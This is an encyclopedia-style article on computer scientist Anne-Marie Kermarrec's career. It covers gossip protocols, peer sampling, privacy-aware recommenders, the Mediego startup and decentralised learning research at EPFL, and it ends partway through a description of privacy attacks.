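# Anne-Marie Kermarrec: research career, the Mediego startup and her professorship at EPFL

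## Education and early research on distributed systems, 1993 to 2008

Anne-Marie Kermarrec (born 1970) is a French computer scientist who works on distributed systems, which are sets of computers that work together on one task by exchanging messages over a network. She has been a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, since January 2020. She was previously a research director at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science and technology, for eleven years, and then ran a startup, Mediego. Much of her research concerns how a very large number of computers can complete a task when no computer controls the rest or has a complete list of them.

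Kermarrec, in her *Curriculum Vitae* of 2024, lists these degrees and posts:

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Master's degree in computer science | University of Rennes |
| 1996 | Doctorate in computer science | University of Rennes |
| 1996–1997 | Researcher | Vrije Universiteit, Amsterdam |
| 1997–1999 | Assistant professor | University of Rennes |
| 2000–2004 | Researcher | Microsoft Research, Cambridge (UK) |
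| 2002 | Habilitation | University of Rennes |
| 2004–2015 | Research director | Inria |
| 2012–2014 | Invited professor | EPFL |
| 2015–2019 | Founder and chief executive, with a 20% research post at EPFL | Mediego |
| 2020– | Full professor | EPFL |

The dates of the Rennes lectureship are uncertain. Academia Europaea's member profile, *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, and her older staff page at the Rennes computing laboratory IRISA, *INRIA Senior Researcher & CEO Mediego*, both list it as 1998 to 2000.

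### Rennes, Amsterdam and Cambridge

According to the Wikipedia article *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, Michel Banâtre supervised her doctorate, which was on data replication in large shared-memory machines. In such a machine, many processors read and write what looks to the programmer like a single memory, although the data sit in many different places. Replication means keeping copies of the same data in several of those places, which gives processors faster access to nearby copies and preserves the data when a component fails. Keeping the copies consistent requires messages, and their number grows with the size of the machine.

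She then spent a year in the Computer Systems group of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam with Andrew Tanenbaum, known for his operating systems textbooks, and Maarten van Steen, who remained a collaborator for years. Back in Rennes, she taught undergraduates operating systems and computer architecture. In March 2000 she moved to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where her colleagues Laurent Massoulié and Ayalvadi Ganesh brought probability theory to her work on networks.

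In December 2002 she defended her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research, on large-scale application-level multicast. Multicast means sending one message to many receivers. More than a decade earlier, engineers had proposed that Internet routers copy the message, but network operators had not widely deployed that scheme. In application-level multicast, the receivers' own computers copy it instead. Most of what Kermarrec published in Cambridge deals with ways of organising those computers.

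### Publish/subscribe and Scribe

In the simplest design, a central server holds the list of receivers and sends each of them a copy. The server's load grows with every receiver, and everything stops if it fails. A peer-to-peer system is a distributed system whose machines share the work as equals, without a central server. It avoids both problems but needs a method for deciding which machine sends what to which others.

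Publish/subscribe is a way of delivering messages in which receivers declare what interests them and senders need not know who the receivers are. A stock exchange could publish price changes this way, and each trader would receive only the prices of the shares they had asked for. By the early 2000s there were many such systems, and it was hard to see what they had in common. In *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (2003), Patrick Eugster and Rachid Guerraoui in Lausanne, Pascal Felber at the Institut Eurécom in the south of France, and Kermarrec tried to identify this common core. The survey became one of the standard references on the subject.

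"The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe" describes how publish/subscribe separates publishers from subscribers in three respects. In space, neither party has the other's address or a count of the other participants. In time, the two need not be connected at the same moment, so a subscriber can receive an event after its publisher has gone offline. In synchronisation, a publisher does not have to wait while producing an event, and a subscriber can do other work until a notification arrives.

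A remote procedure call, in which a program on one machine runs a procedure on another and waits for the reply, does not separate the parties in space or time, and it removes the waiting on only one side. A message queue separates the parties in space and time, but the receiver still has to fetch each message. Of the eight styles of communication that the four authors compared, only publish/subscribe fully separated the parties in all three respects. They argued that this separation lets publish/subscribe systems grow, since the participants have fewer dependencies to coordinate.

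The survey also sorts systems by whether subscribers choose events by topic (a keyword), content (a condition on the event itself, such as a price below some limit) or type. In all of them, an "event service" between publishers and subscribers stores subscriptions and passes events on. If that service runs on a single server, the server is again a bottleneck.

Scribe spreads the work of delivering messages to a group over the participating machines. Miguel Castro, Peter Druschel, Kermarrec and Antony Rowstron described the system in *Scribe* (2002). Scribe runs on top of Pastry, a peer-to-peer routing system that gives every machine a 128-bit identifier. To reach a given identifier, a machine passes the message to one whose identifier shares a longer run of leading digits with the target. Each machine does the same until no closer one exists. With Pastry's usual settings and 100,000 machines,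 this takes fewer than five steps on average.

Each Scribe group, which can stand for a topic, also has an identifier, and the machine whose own identifier is numerically closest to it becomes the root of a tree. To join, a machine sends a message towards the root. Each machine along the route records which machine passed it the message and becomes a branch of the tree. The message stops at the first machine that is already a branch. Suppose the root is 1100 and machine 0111 joins through 1001 and then 1101. If 0100 joins next and its message also reaches 1001, that machine adds a second child and does not pass the message on. The root therefore does not have to process every request to join, and no machine holds the whole list of members. Published messages travel from the root down the branches.

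Castro and colleagues simulated 100,000 machines and 1,500 groups, the largest numbers their simulator could manage. The average machine had 6.2 children across all groups, but one had 1,059. The team added a procedure that let overloaded machines pass children to others, which reduced the maximum to 64. For half of the groups, the average delay was at most 1.68 times that of multicast inside the routers. The busiest network link carried 4,031 messages, compared with 950 for router multicast. Sending a separate copy from the source to each subscriber would have put at least 100,000 messages on one link.

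Scribe performed worse with small groups. With 30,000 groups of eleven members each, its trees had long stretches without branching, and the average machine had to serve 21.2 children, compared with 6.6 for plain one-to-one sending. Removing unnecessary intermediate machines reduced the average to 8.5.

A more basic weakness of a tree is that when a machine fails, every machine below it is cut off until the failed machine's children detect the failure and rejoin by another route. Messages can be lost in the meantime. Scribe provides only best-effort delivery, so applications that need stronger guarantees have to add them.

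### Gossip and its reliability formula

A gossip protocol, or epidemic protocol, has no tree to repair. Each machine repeatedly passes information to a few others chosen at random, so that it spreads like an infection. Alan Demers and colleagues had used the idea in 1987 to keep copies of a database consistent. Kermarrec, Massoulié and Ganesh (2003), in *Probabilistic Reliable Dissemination in Large-Scale Systems*, analysed a very plain version:

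1. Each machine keeps a list of some other machines in the system.
2. A machine with a new message picks k machines at random from its list and sends the message to them. The number k is the fanout.
3. A machine that receives the message for the first time does the same.
4. A machine that already has the message does not forward it again, so the spreading dies out by itself.

With a fanout of 12, the message reaches about 12 machines in the first round and up to 144 more in the second. Nobody checks that it has arrived everywhere. That depends on chance, so the practical question is how large the fanout must be to make it likely.

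Kermarrec and colleagues treated the machines as points and each choice of a target as an arrow from one point to another. The message reaches everyone if a path of arrows leads from the source to every other point. They proved that with n machines and a mean fanout of ln n + c, where ln is the natural logarithm and c is any constant, the probability of this approaches

exp(−e^(−c))

as n grows. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi had found the same expression in 1960 for links that run both ways.

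A machine misses the message if no other machine picks it. Each of the others picks it with probability (ln n + c)/n, so the chance that none does is close to e^(−c)/n. The chance that no machine is missed in this way is then about (1 − e^(−c)/n)^(n−1), which tends to exp(−e^(−c)). This is only an upper limit on the chance that the message reaches every machine, because it could also fail in other ways, such as when a cluster of machines pick one another and no machine outside picks any of them. The longer part of the proof shows that such cases hardly matter when n is large.

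For 10,000 machines, ln n is about 9.2. Taking c = 3 gives a fanout of about 12.2, and the probability of reaching every machine is exp(−0.05), or about 95%. This probability is sensitive to c. It is 37% at a fanout of 9.2 (c = 0), well under 1% at 7.2, and 99.9% at 16.2. The size of the system matters much less. A million machines need a fanout of only 16.8 for the same 95%. This slow growth is the main attraction of gossip for very large systems.

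With c = 3, the expected number of machines that no other machine picks is 0.05, so a message in the remaining 5% will usually miss only one machine out of 10,000.

If half of the 10,000 machines have failed, half of all messages are wasted, and the formula gives a fanout of about 23 to reach all 5,000 survivors with 95% probability. Kermarrec and colleagues also simulated failures without raising the fanout in advance. At a fanout of 13 and with no failures, all of their 100 runs reached every one of 10,000 machines. The share of runs that reached every survivor dropped sharply once more than 20% of the machines had failed, but even when half had failed, the message still reached nearly 100% of the rest. Failures therefore matter little to an application that can tolerate a few missed deliveries, but one that must reach every machine every time needs a higher fanout or some means of recovery.

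Gossip protocols deliberately send redundant copies of each message. With a fanout of 12, they send about 120,000 copies to reach 10,000 machines, and many of these cross the whole network because the targets are random. In the simulations, the busiest link carried 12,800 copies of one message. Grouping nearby machines into 100 clusters of 100, with only a few links between clusters, reduced this to 926. The clustered version was somewhat more fragile, because a whole cluster is cut off if the machines that hold its outside links fail.

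### Random contacts and two test-of-time awards

The formula assumes that each machine picks its targets from a random sample of all the others. In most earlier gossip protocols, every machine kept a complete list of the others, which is impractical in a system of many thousands where machines join and leave every minute. The 2003 paper proposed servers that hand out random partial lists, but noted that the load on each server grows with the size of the system. Kermarrec had already worked on a method that needed no servers.

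*Lightweight Probabilistic Broadcast* (2001), by Eugster, Guerraoui, S. B. Handurukande, Kermarrec and Petr Kouznetsov, describes lpbcast, a protocol that uses gossip messages to update each machine's list of other machines. At regular intervals, a machine sends a message to a few machines on its list, even when it has no news. The message contains new events, the identifiers of events already seen, and the names of machines that have recently joined or left. The receiver removes the machines that left from its own list, adds those that joined, and deletes entries at random if the list is then too long.

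Under the analysis's assumptions, machines gossip in synchronised rounds, at most 5% of messages get lost and at most 1% of machines crash. If the lists are also perfectly random, their length does not affect how fast an event spreads. The system becomes less likely to split into separate parts as it grows.

The lpbcast paper was one of two to win the 2025 Jean-Claude Laprie Award, which recognises influential work on dependable computing that is at least ten years old. According to the award citation in IFIP WG 10.4's *Two Papers Win the 2025 Jean Claude Laprie Award* (2025), lpbcast was the first decentralised and reliable protocol for spreading information, the paper has been cited more than 800 times, and the protocol's uses include a large storage system at CERN.

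The committee slightly overstated the paper's novelty when it wrote that all earlier approaches assumed global knowledge of the participants. Eugster and colleagues had described two earlier systems with partial lists, Directional Gossip and Capt'n Cook, but both relied on a fixed hierarchy, whereas lpbcast made the lists random. Of the ten systems that the committee named as influenced by the paper, Kermarrec had worked on Scribe, SplitStream and Scamp. Like lpbcast, Scamp, which she built with Ganesh and Massoulié, maintains partial lists without a server.

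Once several such schemes existed, the next step was to separate supplying random contacts from using them. Márk Jelasity, Guerraoui, Kermarrec and van Steen called this a peer sampling service in a paper at the 2004 Middleware conference. An application requests a contact, and the service returns the address of a machine in the system, ideally a random one. *Gossip-based Peer Sampling*, by Jelasity, Voulgaris and colleagues, later extended this work.

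Each machine keeps a short list of addresses, each with an age. Once per cycle, it picks a contact from the list and sends its own address, marked as new, with a random selection of the others. The contact replies in the same way. Both machines merge the addresses they receive into their lists, then discard entries until the lists are back to their fixed length.

The main design choice is which entries to discard. Dropping the oldest removes the addresses of dead machines without testing whether they are alive, since a dead machine no longer sends out fresh copies of its address. Dropping the entries a machine has just sent amounts to a swap, so fewer addresses vanish from the system and the load spreads more evenly, but recovery from failures is slower. Jelasity and colleagues found no version that was best at everything, but they did find that the exchange must go both ways, because one-way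 versions can permanently split the network.

In 600 experiments in which the team removed machines at random, networks using the two-way versions never split into disconnected parts before 67% of the machines were gone. After half of the machines failed at once, the version that dropped old entries most aggressively cleared every dead address within five cycles.

Each machine's own stream of contacts looked properly random, but the network of links as a whole did not have the structure of a random graph in any version tested. The earlier theory's formula, exp(−e^(−c)), assumes such a graph, so for a system that gets its contacts in this way, the formula can guide the choice of fanout but is no longer proven to hold.

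The 2004 paper won the Middleware conference's ten-year award in 2014, which is given each year to the most influential paper from a decade earlier. Middleware's *Award Winners* lists the paper's four authors.

### The ASAP team, its students and EuroSys

By the time that paper appeared, Kermarrec was back in Rennes, where she had joined Inria in February 2004. At Inria she led a research group called ASAP ("as Scalable As Possible"), which the Max Planck Institute for Informatics described in a talk notice as working on large-scale dynamic distributed systems. Machines constantly join and leave such systems, and she and van Steen had designed peer sampling for that condition. Their two groups ran a joint project on epidemic methods, EpiNets, from 2005 to 2008, and in 2006 they chaired a workshop on gossip-based networking in Leiden with 60 participants. Massoulié remained a co-author for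 much longer, and dblp's bibliography of her publications includes a paper with him from 2025.

In 2008 a grant from the European Research Council for a project named GOSSPLE turned the group towards personalised search and recommendation.

Kermarrec's 2024 curriculum vitae lists 20 doctoral students who had graduated under her supervision since 2007, all but one of them by 2018. Several stayed in research. Of the first two to graduate, Erwan Le Merrer became a researcher at Inria and Etienne Rivière became a professor at UCLouvain in Belgium. Yann Busnel (2008) became a professor at the Institut Mines-Télécom, and Kévin Huguenin (2010) became an associate professor in Lausanne. Others, including Xiao Bai (Yahoo), Vincent Leroy (Google), and Afshin Moin and Mohammad Alaggan (both Amazon), went to companies that run very large distributed systems.

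In 2004, the year she moved to Inria, Kermarrec helped found EuroSys, the European association for computer systems research within the Association for Computing Machinery. She was its vice-chair from 2013 to 2017.

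## Personalised recommendation, from the GOSSPLE grant to Mediego

GOSSPLE ran for five years, until August 2013, on a European Research Council (ERC) starting grant of €1.25 million, according to *Online recommendations that really are useful* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. According to its CORDIS entry, the project aimed to create a fully decentralised complement to search engines, which would guide each person's search by the preferences of people with similar interests.

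It is based on collaborative filtering, which means recommending items to a person based on what people with similar tastes liked. One common method starts by finding a user's k nearest neighbours (KNN), the k users whose recorded tastes are most similar to that user's. Companies normally do this on their own servers, which hold every user's history. Kermarrec's team objected that only a few companies could afford to store so much data about each user, and that users were increasingly unwilling to hand it over. In the abstract of a 2009 talk, Kermarrec argued for a system in which "every participant stores and controls" their own profile.

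### Finding similar users without a server

*The Gossple Anonymous Social Network* (Bertier, Frey and colleagues, 2010) explains the project with an example. John has moved back to Lyon from the UK and wants an English-speaking baby-sitter for his children, but a web search returns only ordinary French daycare. Alice, in Bordeaux, has discovered that foreign teaching assistants in primary schools are ideal for this, and has tagged a page about them "baby-sitter". John and Alice have never met, but both have bookmarked pages about international schools and British novels. A system that detected this overlap could pass Alice's discovery on to John. The team called the resulting connections an implicit social network, because the system infers them from users' behaviour and nobody has to declare a friendship.

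GOSSPLE builds this network with two gossip protocols that run at the same time. One, peer sampling, supplies each machine with random contacts. The other searches these contacts for people with similar interests and keeps the best of them in a separate list, which had ten entries in the experiments.

Every ten seconds, a machine picks the user in its list of similar users whose entry has gone longest without an update, and swaps lists with that user's machine. Each machine then keeps the best ten of up to 30 candidates, drawn from its own ten, its partner's ten and ten random contacts. The partner's list is useful because people who resemble the partner's user probably resemble the machine's own user too. The random contacts give newcomers a starting point and keep the search from being confined to one small group.

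The basic measure for comparing two users is cosine similarity, which divides the number of items they share by the square root of the product of their profile sizes. If one user has 25 items, the other has 100 and they share 10, the similarity is 10/√2,500, or 0.2. The division prevents someone with a very large profile from looking similar to everyone.

Simply keeping the ten highest scores has a drawback. Suppose that 75% of Bob's interests are in football and 25% in cooking. His closest matches may all be football fans, in which case he never hears about recipes. Bertier and colleagues therefore scored a whole set of neighbours at once:

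score = (v · w) × cos(v, w)^b

Here v has a 1 for every item in Bob's profile, and w records how strongly the set as a whole represents each of those items. The first factor measures the total overlap. The second is largest when the set covers Bob's items in the same proportions as his own profile, and b controls how much this matters. At b = 0 the formula reduces to ranking people one by one. With a larger b, Bob's list of eight would contain six football fans and two cooks.

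There are about 30 million ways to choose ten candidates out of 30, far too many to score every few seconds. Each machine instead builds its list one person at a time, always adding whoever improves the score most, which takes only 255 calculations.

To test the method, the team hid 10% of the items in each user's profile and checked how many appeared in at least one of the ten chosen neighbours' profiles.

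| Data | Simulated users | Hidden items found, neighbours scored one by one | Hidden items found, neighbours scored as a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious (bookmarks) | 50,000 | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| CiteULike (academic references) | 10,000 | 33.6% | 46.3% |
| LastFM (music) | 100,000 | 49.6% | 57.6% |
| eDonkey (shared files) | 100,000 | 30.9% | 43.4% |

The relative gain was largest on Delicious, where one-by-one scoring did worst. Further experiments indicated that set scoring was particularly good at finding rare items.

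The network also formed quickly. Starting from empty lists, a network of 50,000 simulated users reached 90% of its final quality in 14 cycles, or a little over two minutes, and one twice that size needed three more cycles. Traffic settled at 15 kilobits per second per machine. It stayed this low because machines first exchanged a compressed digest of about 600 bytes and requested the full profile of about 13 kB only after a candidate had stayed on the list for five cycles.

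Bertier and colleagues then used the neighbours' profiles to add keywords to searches on Delicious. Adding 30 keywords from ten neighbours' profiles fixed 43% of the searches that had originally failed to find the right page. With 100 neighbours the figure was 47%, but with all users' profiles it dropped to 42%, because common associations drowned out unusual ones such as Alice's. Ten well-chosen neighbours were therefore about as useful as all users combined, which was encouraging for a design in which no machine has all the data.

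### WhatsUp and the privacy problem between users

WhatsUp applied the same network to news. A reader clicks "like" or "dislike" on each item, and these clicks make up the reader's profile.

Kermarrec's earlier gossip protocols aimed to deliver each message to every machine, but a news item should reach only the minority of people it would interest. *WhatsUp* (2010), the first description of the system, changes ordinary gossip in two ways to achieve this. Readers forward an item mainly to people with similar tastes, with some randomness in the choice, and the number of people they forward it to (the fanout) depends on the interest in the item. A dull item soon stops circulating and a popular one spreads widely, without an editor or server controlling the process.

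A later paper, *WHATSUP* (2013), reports tests in simulation, on a cluster and on PlanetLab, a network of machines that research institutions share. The system delivered relevant news more accurately and completely than the alternatives, and kept the robustness of ordinary gossip.

Without a central company, users' machines must compare profiles with each other to find similar users, so each user's tastes go to strangers instead of to a company. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on GOSSPLE acknowledges that decentralisation dealt with privacy towards a central authority but created a privacy problem between users, as well as openings for selfish or malicious ones.

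Bertier and colleagues chose to hide who owns each profile. Each machine gets a randomly chosen proxy that gossips on its behalf. The machine encrypts its profile and sends it to the proxy through an intermediary. The intermediary is in contact with the owner but cannot read the profile, while the proxy can read the profile but is not told whose it is. A single dishonest machine cannot break this arrangement, and a small group of them is unlikely to. The arrangement does not protect people when the contents of a profile are enough to identify them, as they were in search logs that AOL had released in anonymised form. Bertier and colleagues left it to users to keep very sensitive items out of their profiles.

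Forwarding in WhatsUp also reveals information about users, since people pass on what they like. Boutet, Frey and colleagues addressed both leaks in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Collaborative Filtering* (2014) by blurring the profiles that users exchange and making forwarding partly random. Passing on an article is therefore no longer firm evidence of liking it. The random forwarding satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about one person's data.

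### AllYours and the Google award

The ERC awarded €149,236 for a planned startup named AllYours in its 2012 Proof of Concept call, which helps ERC grant holders test the commercial potential of their results. CORDIS's *AllYours, a Distributed Privacy-Aware Instant Item Recommender* describes two versions. Enterprise-AllYours was for small and medium-sized companies that ran news or shopping sites and could not afford to develop personalisation themselves. P2P-AllYours was for individuals, and would have no central server and would disguise users' preferences so that they never had to reveal them. The proposal described storing personal data on users' own machines as a feature of AllYours in general.

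A Google Focused Award paid for related research by Kermarrec and Rachid Guerraoui of EPFL. Guerraoui, her co-author since lpbcast, had also worked on GOSSPLE, and Kermarrec co-directed a joint laboratory of EPFL and Inria. *The Web Alter-Ego project* (Guerraoui and Kermarrec, 2015), a set of slides for a talk at Google in Zurich, proposed that finding like-minded users should be a basic service of the web that any application could use. Their team had one postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students, split between Rennes and Lausanne. HyRec and D2P were two of the project's first results.

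### HyRec: computing recommendations in the browser

HyRec is a compromise between a central server and a peer-to-peer system. Antoine Boutet, Davide Frey, Guerraoui, Kermarrec and Rhicheek Patra presented it at the 2014 Middleware conference. The server stores all the profiles and a table of each user's current neighbours, and users' browsers do the expensive calculations:

1. When a user visits the site, the server assembles a set of candidates from the user's current neighbours, the neighbours of those neighbours, and k random users.
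2. It sends the user's profile and the candidates' profiles to the browser.
3. A small JavaScript program in the browser works out which k candidates are most similar to the user, and which items to recommend.
4. The browser returns the new list of neighbours, and the server updates its table.

With k = 10, the browser compares the user with at most 120 others, however many users the site has. As in GOSSPLE, the candidates are friends of friends and a few random contacts, but one server now holds the lists that were previously stored on the users' machines.

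The team tested HyRec on three sets of film ratings from MovieLens, the largest with 69,878 users and 10 million ratings, and on 782,807 ratings by 59,167 users of the news site Digg. The average similarity of the neighbours HyRec found was within 20% of the ideal, which is calculated by comparing every user with every other. Recommendation quality was less than 13% below the best case. The browser finished its work in under 60 milliseconds on a phone whose processor was already at 50% load, and in under 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

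HyRec's attraction for site owners was its lower cost. The paper's abstract gives a saving of nearly 50% in operating costs and a 100-fold improvement in scalability over a centralised recommender. The 100-fold figure probably refers to profile size, since HyRec's server could handle as many simultaneous requests with profiles of 1,000 items as a conventional one could with profiles of 10. The paper puts the gain for the front-end server at up to 500%.

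On the Digg data, HyRec used 8 kB of traffic per user, compared with about 24 MB for a peer-to-peer recommender. HyRec exchanges data only when a user requests a page, whereas machines in the peer-to-peer design have to keep exchanging profiles, typically every minute, whether or not anyone is reading. The paper gives HyRec's traffic as 3% of the peer-to-peer figure, but 8 kB is about 0.03% of 24 MB, so the printed percentage is 100 times too high if the two amounts are right.

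Boutet and his co-authors had other reasons for not going fully peer-to-peer. Users would have to install special software, and the system would have to handle machines joining and leaving, as well as home routers that block incoming connections. Publishers would also have to give up control of the service. HyRec avoided these problems but did not fulfil GOSSPLE's main promise to users, since it stored nothing on their machines and kept every profile on the publisher's server.

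It also sent other people's profiles to each visitor's browser. The team acknowledged that this could compromise privacy and that the paper did not cover the problem. They were experimenting with using anonymous labels instead of users' names, which fails when the profile itself identifies the user, and with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data.

### D2P: profiles with substitutes

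A recommendation can expose other people even if their profiles stay hidden. If a site recommends an obscure film to Alice because her neighbours liked it, she learns that at least one of them has probably seen it. Differential privacy limits such inferences. It requires that for two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any result R,

P(R | D) / P(R | D′) ≤ e^ε

where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with a person's data as without it, so seeing the result tells an observer very little about that person.

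Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues (2015), in *D2P*, argued for a stronger form of this guarantee in recommenders. Suppose that a system conceals that Bob watched a certain film by listing its sequel instead. Anyone who sees the sequel in his profile can still guess his tastes. D2P therefore aims to protect each item together with every item within some distance λ of it. The distance between two items is

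distance = 1 / (cosine similarity) − 1

so two films with a similarity of 1 are at distance 0, a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.25, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 1. As the similarity approaches 0, the distance grows without limit.

The system first groups each item with all items closer to it than λ. A film's group contains the films whose similarity to it is above 0.8 when λ = 0.25, or above 0.5 when λ = 1. The system then builds an "alter-ego" of each user's profile by substituting items. In the example Guerraoui and Kermarrec gave in Zurich, a film's substitute comes from its own group with probability p and is otherwise a random film. The recommender uses only the alter-egos to find neighbours and make recommendations.

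The choice of p and λ involves a trade-off. Substitutes from a tight group keep the alter-ego close to the real profile, which improves recommendations but weakens privacy, while frequent random substitutes have the opposite effect. Guerraoui and colleagues evaluated D2P on MovieLens and on Jester, a collection of joke ratings.

D2P protects users from one another. But whoever makes the substitutions needs the real profiles, so users have to trust that party unless the substitutions happen on their own machines.

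### Mediego

By the time GOSSPLE's final report appeared, the team was setting up a company to sell a recommendation engine that any web publisher could add to a page. The proposal for Enterprise-AllYours had described this business. Boutet completed a doctorate with Kermarrec in March 2013, then spent a year at Inria helping to start the company, according to his home page, *Assistant Professor (HDR)*.

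The company, Mediego, was founded in 2015, with Kermarrec as chief executive. EPFL's *Anne-Marie Kermarrec receives "Chevalier de la Légion d'honneur"* names her alone as founder, while EIT Digital's notice for a 2016 talk in Rennes, also titled *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, names her and Sébastien Campion, both Inria researchers, as founders. In its first year, Mediego won an i-LAB prize in the national competition for new companies sponsored by the French research ministry (Roman, 2015, *Mediego is one of the winners of the 2015 i-LAB prize*). The investment firm Elaia backed the company, and its clients came to include Le Monde, Ouest-France and Le Figaro.

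One of its products was a newsletter with a different selection of articles for each subscriber. Mediego's *Media : send customized newsletters to your subscribers* explains the procedure to publishers. The publisher adds a piece of JavaScript to every page of its site to track visitors, and Mediego uses the data to build profiles and look for similarities between them. A second tracking code, in the newsletter, lets Mediego link each subscriber to their visits to the site. The algorithm then selects articles within rules that the editors can set, such as a fixed front-page story or a limit on minor news items. Mediego advertised 59% more page views and 68% more sessions but gave no baseline for either figure.

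Mediego's recommendation method came from Kermarrec's research, but the company handled data very differently from what she had called for in 2009. GOSSPLE was to leave each profile under its owner's control, and WhatsUp readers gave their opinions by clicking a button. Mediego instead recorded what people read and combined the records itself. It told publishers that, unlike advertising trackers, it used browsing data to improve the reader's own experience, but that purpose did not give readers control of the data.

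The HyRec paper explains why a publisher would not want a peer-to-peer system. Those reasons also apply to Mediego's customers, but they do not settle who should hold the profiles. In the abstract of a keynote she gave while running the company, Kermarrec (2017) noted that recommenders depend on people giving away information about themselves, which "potentially raises some privacy concerns", and promised to discuss how to build privacy-aware recommenders. The abstract does not discuss who should hold the profiles or mention Mediego or her earlier position.

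In 2017 she received the €20,000 innovation prize that Inria, the French Academy of Sciences and the software company Dassault Systèmes award jointly. The Académie des sciences (2017) cited her work on epidemic algorithms, her work on delivering information to users according to their profiles, and her sustained efforts to bring research into use. IRISA described the prize as one for the transfer of her research to Mediego.

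Welcoming Group bought Mediego in November 2019 to strengthen its position in the newsletter market. Elaia's page on the company lists Campion and Martin Comar as its entrepreneurs, but not Kermarrec, who took up her professorship at EPFL two months after the sale.

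## Professor at EPFL and head of the Scalable Computing Systems Laboratory

Kermarrec had worked with EPFL for eight years before she joined it full-time. She was an invited professor there from 2012 to 2014 and taught a graduate course on large-scale distributed systems. As co-director of the EPFL-Inria International Lab, she ran research with staff in Lausanne and Rennes. While chief executive of Mediego, she kept a 20% research post and, in 2018, began teaching a graduate course on machine learning, according to her curriculum vitae. Her appointment as a full professor was announced in July 2019, four months before the sale of Mediego, and she started in January 2020.

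She has led the Scalable Computing Systems Laboratory (SaCS) since then. In December 2020, EcoCloud, EPFL's centre for sustainable computing, listed her subjects as peer-to-peer systems, epidemic algorithms, distributed infrastructures for machine learning, and personalisation that respects privacy. The laboratory now works mainly on systems that support machine learning.

In 2024 Kermarrec was supervising five doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers. EPFL's staff directory lists five current students, including Rishi Sharma, and two EPFL graduates, Anastasiia Kucherenko and Akash Dhasade. Sharma, Rafael Pires, Martijn de Vos and Sayan Biswas are her main co-authors on decentralised learning. Her group has a Swiss National Science Foundation grant, FRIDAY, for research in this area.

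### One round of decentralised learning

A machine-learning model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means changing them so that the model makes smaller errors on known examples. In federated learning, many machines train on their own data and a central server combines the results. Decentralised learning removes the server. The machines exchange model parameters directly with one another, while each keeps its own data. In the standard version, every machine starts from the same model and repeats three steps:

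1. It trains its model for a while on its own data.
2. It sends the resulting parameters to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It averages what it has received with its own parameters, number by number, and starts the next round from the result.

Suppose three clinics want to predict how many nights a patient will stay, y, from the number of earlier admissions, x. They all use the model y = wx + b and start with w = 0 and b = 0. Each clinic has one patient record and takes one training step, which changes w and b slightly to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, this step sets w to 0.1xy and b to 0.1y.

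| Clinic | Private record | After training | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 admissions, 2 nights | w = 1.0, b = 0.2 | w = 0.7, b = 0.3 |
| B | 1 admission, 3 nights | w = 0.3, b = 0.3 | w = 0.7, b = 0.3 |
| C | 2 admissions, 4 nights | w = 0.8, b = 0.4 | w = 0.7, b = 0.3 |

All three clinics now have a model that draws on all three records, and none has sent a record to anyone. But clinic B received w = 1.0 and b = 0.2 from clinic A. Clinic B knows the starting point and the step size, so it can recover A's record exactly by dividing 1.0 by 0.2 to get five admissions and 0.2 by 0.1 to get two nights.

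Real models have millions of parameters and learn from many examples at once, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead search for data that would have produced the parameters it received. Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024) tried this on 100 machines that each held 16 photographs, in *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*. After one round of training, the reconstructed pictures closely resembled the originals.

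### Shatter: splitting the model

In the clinic example, A could have sent w to one neighbour and b to another without revealing who it was. Neither neighbour could have recovered the whole record, although the one that received b could still have worked out the two nights. Biswas and colleagues built a system called Shatter on this principle and described it in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2025. The co-authors included Laurent Massoulié, who had worked with Kermarrec on the gossip reliability formula two decades earlier.

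Each machine in Shatter runs k "virtual nodes", small programs on remote computers that send and receive on its behalf. A round works as follows:

1. The machine trains its model on its own data.
2. It divides the parameters at random into k equal chunks that do not overlap, and gives one chunk to each virtual node. All machines use the same division, and it stays the same from round to round.
3. Each virtual node sends its chunk to r other virtual nodes and receives r chunks in return. The network that connects them changes at random every round.
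4. The virtual nodes pass what they have received to their own machine, which averages each parameter separately. If two copies of a parameter arrive, the machine gives each copy and its own value a weight of one third. If none arrives, it keeps its own value.

Every parameter still reaches other machines, so none of the training is wasted. Recipients cannot tell which machine a chunk came from or which chunks belong together.

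Biswas and colleagues proved that the expected number of parameters one machine receives from another falls as k grows. With 100 machines and r = 8, it falls only slightly, from about 8.1% of the other machine's parameters per round without splitting to about 7.7% with 16 virtual nodes. But without splitting, that average reflects an chance of about 8.1% of receiving the complete model. With 16 virtual nodes, the parameters usually arrive as one anonymous sixteenth of a model, which is far less useful to an attacker.

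### The link with gossip

Shatter's changing network comes from Epidemic Learning, a method that Kermarrec, Guerraoui and four co-authors presented in 2023. Each machine sends its model to a new random set of machines every round, as in a gossip protocol, whereas in standard decentralised learning it keeps the same neighbours throughout. This mixes information from distant machines into each model sooner.

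Biswas and colleagues proved that a fixed number of recipients, r, is enough to get the best convergence rate in their analysis, however many machines take part. Kermarrec's 2003 formula, by contrast, called for a fanout of about ln n, because a message had only one chance to reach all n machines. In training, parameters that a machine misses in one round can still influence it later through other machines' averages. If H is the number of training steps per round and T the number of rounds, Biswas and colleagues' bound on the remaining slope of the error (the average squared gradient) shrinks in the long run as 1/√(nHT), so four times as many machines halve it.

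Biswas and colleagues pointed out that a peer sampling service could supply the necessary random contacts, and cited the one that Kermarrec had helped design. In their experiments, however, a central coordinator generated the network, so the results do not cover the slightly less random networks that peer sampling produces in practice.

### Attacks and results

The team tested three attacks by participants who follow the protocol but study everything they receive:

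- Membership inference tries to establish whether a given example was in a machine's training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they have trained on.
- Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct the training data, as in the experiment with photographs.
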